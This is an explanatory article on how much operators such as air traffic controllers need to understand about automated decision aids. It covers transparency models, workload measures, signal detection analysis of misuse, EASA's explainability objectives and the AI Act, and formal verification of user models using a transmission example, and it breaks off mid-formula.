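# How much operators need to understand about automated systems, and how time pressure and workload change the answer

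## What does it mean to understand an automated system?

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that carry out tasks people used to do. Much of it concerns operators (regulators call them end users), the people who use or supervise an automated system while it runs, such as air traffic controllers, pilots, plant operators and drone crews. Operators seldom build the systems they supervise, and nobody expects them to know what the engineers know. But they still have to decide, often quickly and during other work, whether to act on the system's output. Psychologists, engineers and regulators have argued for decades about how much operators need to understand to make that decision.

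Suppose an air traffic controller is handling two aircraft at the same altitude. Aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B is flying north, and in about six minutes both will reach the point where their tracks cross. A computer detects the conflict and proposes, on the controller's screen, that B turn 20 degrees left to pass behind A. If the controller accepts, the system transmits the instruction to B's cockpit. If not, the controller has to find another solution. The controller has about two minutes to decide, because a turn this gentle would not leave a comfortable gap if B started it later.

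The case is invented, but the US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes a similar system, then in field trials, that would give controllers "resolution advisories", or recommended manoeuvres for separating aircraft. The book also sets out a ten-level scale of automation. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. The controller's tool is at level 5. At level 6, B would turn unless the controller vetoed the manoeuvre within the two minutes. A decision aid recommends a choice and leaves the decision to the operator, so the term fits level 6 less well.

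### Five things a controller might know

Someone who claims that this controller "understands" the aid could mean any of the following.

- What is it doing? It is proposing a left turn for B in order to resolve the conflict with A. This sounds trivial, but in systems with several modes of operation it can go badly wrong. The crew of an Airbus A320 that crashed at Strasbourg had apparently confused two modes of the flight automation, vertical speed and flight path angle, according to the National Research Council.
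- What will it do next? On acceptance it will transmit the turn, and once B is clear of A it will propose a turn back to the original course. If the controller does nothing, it will do nothing.
- Why this turn? Turning B adds fewer miles than turning A, say, and a third aircraft overhead rules out a climb.
- How does it work inside? This is the general method behind every proposal: how the program predicts tracks, where its wind data come from, how it trades delay against distance.
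- Where does it fail? Suppose that the aid has no weather data, and that a thunderstorm lies to B's left.

An operator can easily have one of these pieces of knowledge without the others. A controller who knows only that the aid has no weather data will correctly reject the turn, even without knowing how the program predicts tracks. A colleague who knows the prediction method but not that weather data is missing might well accept it. Knowing the aid's reasons doesn't reliably prevent this mistake either. It may be true that turning B adds the fewest miles, and the list of reasons reveals the fault only if the controller notices that it leaves out weather.

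Knowledge of how a system works inside is mostly needed by the people who build and certify it, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency separates explanation for developers from explanation for operators along roughly this line. Operators can less easily leave knowledge of how the system fails to specialists. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues. The team had first defined a mental model as someone's understanding of how something works. After the study, they widened the definition to include how the system fails and what workarounds exist.

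### Mental models, situation awareness and transparency

An operator's mental model is what they believe about how a system behaves and what it will do next. People can use such a model to mentally simulate the system. For example, the National Research Council points out that an air traffic controller presumably has a model for predicting whether two aircraft with known positions and velocities will collide. Operators build these models through training and experience, and may not notice when the models are wrong or incomplete.

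Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is currently happening. The standard definition, which comes from the engineer Mica Endsley and is used in the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), is perceiving the relevant elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. For example, an air traffic controller perceives two symbols on the radar display, comprehends that they represent aircraft converging at the same altitude, and projects that the aircraft will meet.

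A mental model is fairly stable, while situation awareness needs constant renewal. The operator uses the model to interpret the changing situation. To reject the bad turn, the controller needs to know both that the aid has no weather data, which is part of the mental model, and that there is a storm to the left of B, which is part of situation awareness.

Transparency is a property of the information that a display gives during operation about what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) explains that some engineers call a system transparent when the user can see through it, as when a surgeon or diver works a remote arm and forgets that the machine is there. Confusingly, research on supervision uses the word in nearly the opposite sense,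 to mean that the operator can see into the automation, which requires making the automation more noticeable.

An explanation is an account of how or why a system reached a particular output, and it can come before, during or after the event. The National Academies treat explainability as the backward-looking part of transparency and call the real-time part display transparency. The two overlap. For example, a line on the controller's screen that reads "climb blocked by traffic above" is both transparency and a very short explanation. The separate terms are still useful because an explanation can wait for a training session or a debriefing, but the controller has to be able to use a transparent display within the two minutes.

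Many designers decide what to display with the help of a scheme from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, called the SAT model. They borrowed the three-part structure of Endsley's definition and applied it to what an operator needs to know about an "agent", meaning a piece of automation that can plan and act towards goals. The scheme sorts displayed information into three levels:

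1. Purpose: the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. (Turn B left 20 degrees to resolve the conflict with A.)
2. Reasoning: why it proposes that action, and which constraints it took into account. (Fewest added miles; climb blocked.)
3. Projected outcome: what it expects to happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain the projection is. (B passes seven miles behind A, give or take one.)

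Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate aspects of transparency, any of which a designer may leave out, whereas each level of Endsley's situation awareness builds on the one before. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. When they offered this example in 2014, it was a conjecture without experimental support.

The scheme only partly matches the list of five. It has a level each for what the aid is doing, why, and what should follow. It leaves out almost all of the inner workings, which seems right for a display read during operation. Knowledge of where the system fails doesn't fit neatly into one level. Chen and colleagues put reliability and likelihood of error under projected outcomes, and the history of past performance under both reasoning and outcomes. A designer could therefore build all three levels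 into the controller's screen and never mention the missing weather data. Van de Merwe and colleagues also cite an earlier review which found that experimenters had disagreed about which information belongs to which level, so two studies of "level 2" may have shown their participants rather different information.

The scheme aims for what researchers call calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, rather than for more trust in automation. If the display shows that the aid is unreliable, an operator who understands the display should trust the aid less.

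### Time pressure and workload

Time pressure means the operator has less time to decide than it would take to check the information fully. Workload is the total demand that current tasks place on the operator's limited mental capacity. The two often occur together and are easy to confuse.

Time pressure and high workload can occur separately. Suppose the converging aircraft are the only traffic in the sector on a quiet night, but the alert comes late. The controller can give it full attention, but has only twenty seconds for a check that takes a minute. Now suppose the aid flags the same conflict twenty minutes ahead during the afternoon peak, while the controller is separating a dozen other aircraft and answering radio calls. The decision isn't urgent, but the controller may never find a free half-minute to think about it. Extra time would help in the first case, but in the second the controller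 needs fewer tasks or advice that takes less effort to check.

Measures of workload also blur the distinction between workload and time pressure. Some engineering models define workload as the time that tasks require divided by the time available, which makes time pressure part of workload. The most familiar questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), includes "temporal demand" as one of its six scales. The others are mental demand, physical demand, effort, frustration and performance. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. Each person rates every scale from 0 to 100, then picks from each of the fifteen possible pairs of scales the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it. The final score, also between 0 and 100, is the sum of the weighted ratings divided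 by 15.

Suppose the afternoon controller gives these ratings, with weights in brackets: mental demand 80 (5), temporal demand 90 (4), effort 70 (3), performance 40 (2), frustration 50 (1), physical demand 10 (0). The weighted sum is 1,100 and the score is about 73.

People usually fill in the NASA-TLX after a whole block of work, so the score can't be used to tell which moments were hard. To measure workload trial by trial, Tatasciore and colleagues used the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique in one of their experiments. After every trial, participants had five seconds to rate their workload from 1 (very low) to 10 (very high). Researchers can use these ratings to find the difficult trials, but not to learn what made them difficult. Both methods rely on self-reports, and some researchers add physical measures such as pupil size or heart rate variability.

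### Misuse, disuse and how to measure them

An operator's response to an aid's advice shows whether the operator understands the aid well enough. An operator can misuse the aid by accepting wrong advice, or disuse it by rejecting correct advice. The terms come from Parasuraman and Riley, who defined misuse more broadly as any overreliance on automation, including a failure to monitor it. The narrower definition covers the cases that experimenters can count.

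Chen and colleagues matched these terms to those of signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about telling signals from noise. They treated correct advice as the signal.

| Advice | What the controller does | Term for the use of the aid | Signal detection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Proper use | Hit |
| Right | Rejects | Disuse | Miss |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | False alarm |
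| Wrong | Rejects and finds a good alternative | Proper disuse | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Rejects but chooses a bad alternative | Error | None |

In the table, "false alarm" means that a person has accepted wrong advice. This differs from the everyday meaning, which is a warning from a machine when there is no danger.

Misunderstanding false alarms is a common cause of disuse. The National Research Council gives the example of a warning system that catches 999 of every 1,000 hazards and goes off wrongly in only 5.9% of safe situations. If one situation in a thousand is hazardous, only about one alarm in sixty is real. An operator who doesn't know this will probably conclude that the device is broken and start to ignore it. As part of the remedy, the Council suggests telling operators in advance that many alarms will be false when the hazard is rare.

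Experiments simplify decisions, as the last row of the table shows. Tatasciore and colleagues asked participants to choose between two vehicles for a mission, so anyone who rejected the wrong vehicle was left with the right one. The controller who refuses to turn B left still has to choose from every other heading, speed and altitude, and some of those options are worse than the left turn.

Two proportions summarise a set of such decisions. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. Neither means much alone. An operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate and catches no errors at all. Researchers therefore combine the two into a measure of sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"), and a measure of bias, *c*:

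*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

*c* = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The false alarm rate is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. The function z takes a proportion and gives the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that proportion of the area under the normal, bell-shaped curve lies. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. Sensitivity is zero when the operator accepts wrong advice as often as right advice, and it grows as the operator gets better at telling the two apart. The value of *c* is negative when the operator is biased toward agreeing with the advice and positive when the operator is biased toward rejecting it.

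For example, a controller with a hit rate of 0.90 and a correct rejection rate of 0.60 has a false alarm rate of 0.40. Since z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.40) is about −0.25, sensitivity is 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.53, and bias is −0.5 × (1.28 − 0.25), or about −0.51. This controller can tell right instructions from wrong ones fairly well but leans toward accepting them, and accepts four of every ten wrong instructions.

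Leaning toward yes can be reasonable. If the aid is right 80% of the time, this controller makes the correct choice in 84% of cases. A controller with the same sensitivity and no bias would have a hit rate and a correct rejection rate of about 0.78 each, and would be correct in only 78% of cases. But these percentages give a needless rejection the same weight as a turn into a thunderstorm. How much bias is too much depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which neither formula includes.

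Small samples can also distort the figures. The function z has no finite value at 0 or 1, so Tatasciore and colleagues replace a rate of 1 with one that is half a trial lower. If an operator accepts all 50 recommendations, of which 40 are right and 10 are wrong, the adjusted rates are 0.9875 and 0.95, and *d′* is about 0.6 even though the operator has not discriminated between right and wrong advice at all. It is safer to read *d′* alongside the two raw rates. All of these measures apply only to advice that the aid gives, so they leave out cases where the aid misses a conflict and the controller, relying on the aid, misses it too.

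### The price of knowing more

Operators who understand too little about an automated system miss its errors, because the turn toward the storm looks to them like any other turn. Giving them more information could help, but they need time to read it and attention to absorb it. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as displays carried more information. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the opposing argument that showing the automation's reasoning directly saves the operator the effort of working it out, so a good design might not add to workload. The National Academies are less optimistic about long explanations, because people generally cannot take them in when workload is high.

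If the controller has two minutes and spends ninety seconds reading a full account of the aid's reasoning, thirty seconds remain to look at the traffic, and nobody has been watching the other aircraft. The practical question is how much the controller needs to know, and when, to catch the wrong turn without spending the full two minutes finding out.

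## What does a developer know that an operator does not need?

One way to work out what the controller needs is to start with everything the aid's developers know and remove whatever the controller could never use. Suppose the developers trained a neural network on records of how controllers had resolved past conflicts. A program adjusted many thousands of numbers inside the network until its proposals resembled the recorded resolutions. Nobody wrote a rule to turn B left, so the developers can't point to a line of code behind that proposal, but they know a lot about how the network behaves.

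### Two views of the same aid

The left column of the table lists what the developers might know, with invented figures, and the right column lists what the controller could do with that knowledge.

| What the developers know | What the controller needs |
|---|---|
| Training data: 400,000 conflicts in this airspace, with positions, speeds, altitudes and forecast winds, but no weather radar | The aid can't take storms into account. If there is one near the proposed track, find another solution. |
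| Architecture: how many layers the network has, and how it scores each possible manoeuvre | The proposal is the manoeuvre with the highest score. The runner-up may be almost as good. |
| Test results: 215 unsafe proposals in 20,000 test conflicts | The aid is usually right, but the traffic still deserves a look before accepting. |
| Error rates by type of conflict: 0.5% if both aircraft are flying level, 12% if either is climbing or descending | Check proposals for climbing or descending aircraft with particular care. If there is no time to check, use standard procedures. |
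| Confidence score: how the program computes it, and how often a high score turns out to be wrong | What "low confidence" on the screen means, and what to do when it appears. |

The error rates need the most translation for the controller. The developers tested the network on 20,000 conflicts that they had kept out of the training data. It made 95 unsafe proposals in the 19,000 conflicts where both aircraft were flying level (0.5%), and 120 in the 1,000 where at least one was climbing or descending (12%). The overall error rate is about 1.1%, but a controller who knows only that figure will trust the aid far too much when an aircraft is climbing or descending and slightly too little when both are level. The controller needs to know to check proposals more carefully when an aircraft is climbing or descending, but doesn't need to remember the percentages.

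This works because the controller can see on the display that an aircraft is climbing. Suppose the developers also find that errors cluster where the wind changes sharply between two altitudes. That matters just as much, but a controller cannot notice it during a shift, so the developers would have to make the software detect those conditions and give a warning. Instead of a shortened version of the developers' knowledge, operators need to know the limits they can recognise themselves, and they need the system to warn them about the rest.

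Controllers also know things that the developers don't. An experienced controller may know that storms build up over a certain ridge on summer afternoons, and that crews start refusing turns toward it before the first storm shows on radar. The training records include controllers' decisions to avoid such turns on stormy days but no weather data, so the network cannot connect those decisions to storms. The developers may find a few hundred disagreements between the network and the controllers in their test results, but they would have to ask a controller to explain them.

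The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives a cockpit example in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024). Pilots can get weather information from several sources with different values and reliability, so in a two-pilot aircraft each pilot needs to know which source the other has used. A developer who had never watched a crew at work might well leave the source off the screen. EASA also expects manufacturers to keep collecting data from daily operation, partly to find out whether conditions have drifted from those they assumed during design.

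Pilots' representatives want more openness than the right-hand column offers. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, the European Cockpit Association says that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It wants this openness so that people can scrutinise the systems, investigate failures and make improvements, which is mostly work for certifiers, investigators and engineers. The association also warns that an AI system at the limits of its design conditions may stop giving answers or make up solutions without telling the end user, which concerns the pilot in flight more directly.

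### EASA's four audiences

EASA's concept paper gives companies seeking approval for a machine-learning system, which EASA calls applicants, an early idea of what the agency will expect, but it isn't law. It consists largely of numbered objectives, many followed by "anticipated means of compliance", or suggested ways to meet them. At first, EASA will not accept machine learning in the most safety-critical software.

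The agency defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application arrives at its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. That information is the explanation. This definition is broader than the National Academies' because it includes information that reaches the operator before the system acts.

EASA identifies four groups of people who need explanations:

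- those who develop the system, such as software engineers and data scientists
- those who approve it, such as certification authorities
- those who work with it, such as flight crews and air traffic controllers
- those who analyse afterwards what it did, such as maintenance staff and accident investigators

Developers, certifiers and investigators all want a very detailed view of the system's inner workings, for similar reasons. They want to establish how inputs lead to outputs, find the model's boundaries, expose bias in the data, and identify the kinds of input on which the model performs badly. EASA calls this development and post-operational explainability. Operational explainability is for end users, and EASA's motives for it are to help build their trust, help them anticipate what the system will do, and help them understand its actions and decisions.

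EASA divides these motives oddly. It lists finding errors only for developers and building trust only for operators, although the controller about to approve a turn toward a storm is the last person who can catch the error. EASA is more careful elsewhere in the paper, where it acknowledges that an explanation which warns of a malfunction won't increase trust, and treats explanation as only one of many influences on trust, along with the end user's experience and the system's predictability. It also considers an explanation relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate, a test that doesn't involve trust.

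### More authority, more explanation

According to EASA, how much explanation the end user needs depends on how much authority the system has. Its 2024 paper divides AI systems into three levels, each with two sublevels.

| Level | What the system does | EASA's example | What the end user needs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves the information the end user works with | Better detection of nearby traffic on the flight deck | Nothing beyond what existing systems explain |
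| 1B | Helps the end user choose | An assistant that finds the best diversion | Enough to decide whether to use the output |
| 2A | Carries out allotted tasks toward the end user's goal | Conflict detection and resolution | Enough to cooperate |
| 2B | Shares goals with the end user and adjusts plans and tasks jointly | A virtual co-pilot for single-pilot flights | Enough to negotiate and argue |
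| 3A | Decides and acts, and the end user can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override when necessary |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no end user |

The controller's aid would probably count as Level 2A, because the system transmits the turn once the controller has accepted it. If the controller had to read the new heading to the crew over the radio, the same proposal would belong to Level 1B, where the end user carries out every action. The controller has to judge the same turn in both cases, so the explanation probably shouldn't differ much. The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 matters more when a Level 2 system acts on its own decision and the end user must notice in time that something is wrong.

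For both kinds of Level 2 system, EASA expects designers to balance what the job requires, how detailed the explanation is and how much mental effort it takes to process. EASA is vaguest about Level 3A, where the drone supervisor no longer watches any single aircraft continuously and so may know little about the situation when one needs help. In this case, EASA asks for "the appropriate level of explanation or information" and says it expects to develop further guidance.

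### Ten objectives for the operator's explanation

EASA's objectives for operational explainability are EXP-10 to EXP-19. Under EXP-10, the applicant determines what kind of explanation is needed for each output that matters to the end user's task. A turn instruction and a list of aircraft due in the next hour will probably need different kinds. Under EXP-11, the explanations must be clear and unambiguous, so that the end user perceives them correctly, understands them in the context of the task and can act on them.

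EXP-12 is the objective on relevance. EASA lists six things that an explanation might contain, which for the controller's aid could look like this:

- the goal: to separate A and B with as little extra flying as possible
- the background of the training: three years of civil traffic in this airspace
- the usual way of reasoning: how much weight the network gives to distance, delay and nearby traffic
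- the elements it considered in this case: A, B, the aircraft overhead and the forecast wind
- the trade-offs: two extra miles for B in exchange for a wider gap
- the data sources: radar, flight plans and the 06:00 wind forecast

None of the six entries includes the fact that weather data is missing. EASA's list, like the SAT model, has no separate category for what the system leaves out or where it tends to fail.

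Under EXP-13 the applicant chooses the level of abstraction, EASA's term for how much detail an explanation contains. The choice should reflect the task, the situation, and the end user's expertise and general trust in the system. A novice may need detail that an expert can do without. EASA also suggests that end users who trust the system might accept less detail, while those with low trust might ask for more before accepting a decision. This probably describes people's behaviour accurately, but it is a risky basis for design, because the controller who trusts the aid too much would get the least detail and is also the most likely to approve a bad turn.

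Under EXP-14, end users should be able to adjust the level of detail if a system allows customisation. EASA describes three ways to set it. The designer can fix a default, the end user can choose a setting in advance, or the system can change the level itself as the context changes, within limits set at the design stage. Researchers call it adaptable transparency when the operator chooses and adaptive transparency when the system does. Adaptive transparency gives the operator one more automated behaviour to understand, since a short explanation could mean that the case is simple or that the system has classified the operator as busy.

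Under EXP-15, the applicant decides when explanations become available, considering the urgency of the situation, the end user's needs and the effect on the operation. EASA gives the example of a system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear. The crew should know before the gear comes down, because it changes how the aircraft flies and advance notice avoids startling them. The more short-term the action, the more EASA wants the information to come before it. Information on long-term strategy can come while the system is acting.

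Under EXP-16, the end user should be able to ask for an explanation, or for more detail, when needed. This allows layered explanation, in which the operator sees a short output first and opens further detail in steps. EASA doesn't specify the number of layers or what belongs in each, and comparing layered displays with simpler ones requires experiments.

EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. This one-sentence objective is the only one on validity, and EASA suggests no means of compliance. But validity is a serious problem for neural networks. For computer vision, EASA mentions techniques such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result, and local approximation, which uses a simpler model to imitate a complicated one near a single case. The simpler model can give the right output for the wrong reason. If the screen shows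 "fewest added miles" when the network responded to a quirk of the training data, the controller gets a clear, concise and relevant explanation that is false.

The last two objectives deal with a system that has left the conditions it was designed for. For the machine-learning part, this range of conditions is called the operational design domain. On the development side, EASA asks applicants to build systems that monitor whether inputs lie inside this domain (EXP-05), whether outputs stay within expected performance boundaries (EXP-06), and whether confidence in an output is high enough (EXP-07). Under EXP-18, training and instructions must include procedures for end users to follow when the monitoring reports a problem. Under EXP-19, end users must receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct the situation.

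A monitor of this kind would handle the sharp wind changes well, because the aid receives wind data and the developers can specify the range in which they tested it. It would miss the storm, because the aid has no weather input to compare with a permitted range. All the aid's inputs would look normal, and it might well report high confidence in the left turn. The developers could add a weather feed for the monitor alone, but only if they had realized that storms matter. Otherwise, the controller has to know already that the aid doesn't take storms into account.

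### What EASA says about urgent decisions

In its guidance on detail, EASA claims that end users need concise explanations in more time-critical situations, because a long explanation loses its value if they can't absorb it. The system can offer more detail when the situation is not critical and workload is low. EASA goes further in its guidance on timing, where it gives time-critical situations as an example of when to explain afterwards. It claims that end users in such situations don't need an explanation in real time and would not benefit from one.

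These claims lead to different designs, one with a short reason on the screen and one without. EASA doesn't say how many seconds separate the two cases. Perhaps it is better to divide them by who makes the decision. If the system has already acted and the end user only has to keep up, the reason can usually wait. But if the controller has twenty seconds to approve the turn and no reason is shown, they have to approve or reject it based on the proposal alone. A few words such as "climb blocked by traffic above" could help, or they could take attention the controller needs for the radar display.

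EASA presents both claims as design guidance and cites no experiment for either. They are plausible, and Chen and colleagues made a similar conjecture ten years earlier, but agreement among designers is not evidence of how the hit rate or the correct rejection rate changes. Experiments with operators who have only seconds to decide are a better test.

### Latent explainability

Some explanations don't have to appear on the screen. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what end users learn in training about how an AI system works. During operation, they use this knowledge to interpret what the system does, in effect explaining its behaviour to themselves. Before operation, they can also learn how their own airline or other organisation has customised the system.

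Latent knowledge lets a controller who knows about the missing weather data reject the turn toward the storm without any explanation on the screen. It takes up none of the two minutes and still works when the software detects no problem. In EASA's scheme, it is the most promising answer to the shortage of time, provided that people remember their training under pressure. Only evidence on training can show whether they do.

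The controller's knowledge also has to stay accurate. If retraining removes the network's weakness with climbing aircraft, the controller will go on distrusting good advice, and if it introduces a new weakness, the controller won't look for it. EASA's more recent proposals reduce this problem. The agency told Halldale that it does not currently permit systems in certified environments to keep learning during operation. Developers have to retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. The aid therefore stays the same between updates, and each update is an opportunity to tell controllers what has changed, though this may not happen.

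### From guidance to rules

EASA has begun to turn the concept paper into regulation. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, take Issue 02 as the basis and divide the work into four parts: a general framework, guidance on how to comply with it, changes to the rules of the aviation sectors that the EU's AI Act names, and changes to the rules of other sectors such as aerodromes. EASA intends to amend the regulations on licences for aircrew and air traffic controllers, among others. These licensing regulations would be a natural place to require training on an aid's limits.

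EASA published the general framework on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It contains detailed specifications, means of compliance and guidance, according to the full title given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It was open for comment for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace, a news site on drone traffic, and addresses Level 1 and Level 2 systems. EASA told Halldale that operational explainability and human-centred design are key to ensuring that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. That is closer to what the controller needs than the emphasis on trust in the 2024 list of motives.

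A second proposal is supposed to connect this framework to the existing rules for each area of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) and Unmanned Airspace both reported that EASA planned it for 2026. EASA (2026) did not list it among its recent deliverables in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors in Kuala Lumpur. The list does include Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA published on 3 June, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the new issue extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

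The Kuala Lumpur paper also has a revised list of levels. A new Level 0 covers AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision. Level 1 AI helps people acquire information, analyse it or decide. Level 2 AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. Level 0 makes it clearer which systems need no operational explanation, at least as long as their results don't reach an operator by some other route. Systems like the controller's aid may be a long way off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 system to be approved before 2035.

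In the same paper, EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for, and whether people can realistically do what is expected of them in both normal and abnormal operations. Both questions would be useful for the conflict aid. If its safety depends on controllers checking every proposal for a climbing aircraft, someone should find out whether they can do that during the afternoon peak.

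### The AI Act's duties

Much of the pressure for new rules comes from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to that section. Two of the Act's articles concern what people need to know.

Article 13 deals with information for deployers, the organisations or people that use a system under their own authority. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with clear instructions that cover its intended purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks, the human oversight arrangements and, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. The deployer of the controller's aid would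 normally be the air traffic service, so a manufacturer could satisfy Article 13 with a good manual even if the controllers on shift never read it.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it runs. The design has to let them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. It must also let them remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Oversight measures should match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The article would cover most of the right-hand column in the first table, but not the network's architecture.

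The Act reaches most of aviation indirectly. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation safety law, Regulation 2018/1139, so that new aviation rules on AI safety components, including those EASA proposes, are supposed to take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 into account. For high-risk systems that fall directly under the Act, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. EASA's rulemaking will mainly determine when similar duties apply to an air traffic control aid.

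Neither the Act nor EASA's guidance specifies how a manufacturer should prove that operators understand enough. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA doesn't specify tools or processes for meeting its objectives on trustworthiness analysis and AI assurance. The objectives on explanation leave similar freedom. To meet EXP-12, an applicant could show controllers a mix of right and wrong proposals, with and without the explanation, and compare their hit rates and correct rejection rates. The suggested means of compliance describe what an explanation might contain, but they don't include such a test or set how many wrong proposals controllers would have to catch.

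## What is the least an operator must know?

EASA leaves manufacturers to decide what an operator's explanation should contain. For some machines, engineers can calculate how much the operator needs to know. Asaf Degani, a human factors researcher then at NASA, and the computer scientist Michael Heymann published two papers on this in the journal *Human Factors*. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002) shows how to check whether a simplified description of a machine is good enough for its operator. *Formal Analysis and Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (2007) adds a procedure for finding the smallest description that is good enough.

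### Running the manual against the machine

The method needs four things.

- The machine: a list of all the states it can be in, and of the transitions between them. The operator triggers some transitions, and the machine makes others by itself.
- The task: which differences between states matter to the operator. A driver may need to know whether a vehicle is in a low or a high gear range, but not the oil pressure.
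- The user model: the simplified description of the machine that the operator gets from training and manuals. An operator's mental model may be worse than this, if they have forgotten part of the manual, or better, if they have learned from experience.
- The interface: the controls the operator can use and the events and displays they can observe.

The analyst runs the machine and the user model in parallel, starting each in its initial state. Whenever the operator does or observes something, the machine moves to its next state and the user model moves to the state it predicts. If the machine changes in a way the operator can't observe, only the machine moves. A computer can check for three kinds of defect in every combination of machine state and user-model state that a sequence of events could produce.

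- In an error state, the user model puts the machine in one mode when it is really in another.
- In a blocking state, also called a restricting state, the machine can do something that the user model leaves out.
- In an augmenting state, the user model includes something that the machine can't do at that moment.

### A transmission with eight gears

Heymann and Degani use the semi-automatic transmission of a large vehicle as an example. Combéfis and Pecheur (2009) rework it with standard computer science tools in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*. Combéfis and Pecheur use "mental model" for what Degani and Heymann call the user model. The transmission has eight gears at three levels. The driver changes level by pushing a lever up or pulling it down. Within each level, the transmission changes gear automatically as the speed changes, and the driver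 can hear the engine when it does.

| Current gear | Lever pushed up | Lever pulled down |
|---|---|---|
| low-1 or low-2 | Goes to medium | Not possible |
| low-3 | Goes to high | Not possible |
| medium-1 or medium-2 | Goes to high | Goes to low |
| high-1, high-2 or high-3 | Not possible | Goes to medium |

The driver's task is to know which level the transmission is in and which it will enter next. Suppose the manual describes only the three levels. The driver then knows that pushing the lever up from low leads to medium or high, but can't tell which, and guesses medium. The vehicle starts in low-1 and speeds up.

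| Event | Actual gear | Driver's belief | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | low-1 | low | They agree |
| Automatic upshift | low-2 | low | They agree |
| Automatic upshift | low-3 | low | They agree |
| Driver pushes the lever up | high-1 | medium | Error state. It is also an augmenting state, because the driver thinks that another push up is possible. |
| Driver pulls the lever down | medium | low | Error state. It is also a blocking state, because the lever can go down again and the driver thinks that it can't. |

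If the driver pulled the lever down to slow the vehicle on a steep hill, the vehicle is now in a higher gear than they think. Even though the driver read the manual correctly, its description was too simple for them to predict what the lever would do.

### Finding the smallest model that works

A manual listing all eight gears would solve the problem, but the driver needs less detail. The smallest adequate model merges the gears that the driver never has to tell apart. Combéfis and Pecheur's procedure starts with the largest possible groups and splits them only when necessary.

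1. Group the gears by the lever movements they allow. This gives low (up only), medium (up and down) and high (down only).
2. Check whether the same event takes every gear in a group to the same group. Low fails the check, because pushing up leads from low-1 and low-2 to medium but from low-3 to high. Low-3 gets its own group.
3. Check again. Pushing up now has the same result for low-1 and low-2, but an automatic upshift doesn't. It takes low-1 to low-2, which is in the same group, and low-2 to low-3, which isn't. A driver who treated low-1 and low-2 as the same gear would hear an upshift and not know whether the next push led to medium or high. They have to be separate too.
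4. Check again. Both medium gears lead to high on a push and to the same low gear on a pull. All three high gears lead to medium on a pull. Nothing else needs splitting.

The result has five states: low-1, low-2, low-3, medium and high. The driver has to keep track of the gear in low but can ignore it in medium and high.

Combéfis and Pecheur call a model like this a full-control model. After any sequence of events, it has to meet two conditions:

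*A*<sub>c</sub>(user model) = *A*<sub>c</sub>(machine)

*A*<sub>o</sub>(machine) ⊆ *A*<sub>o</sub>(user model)

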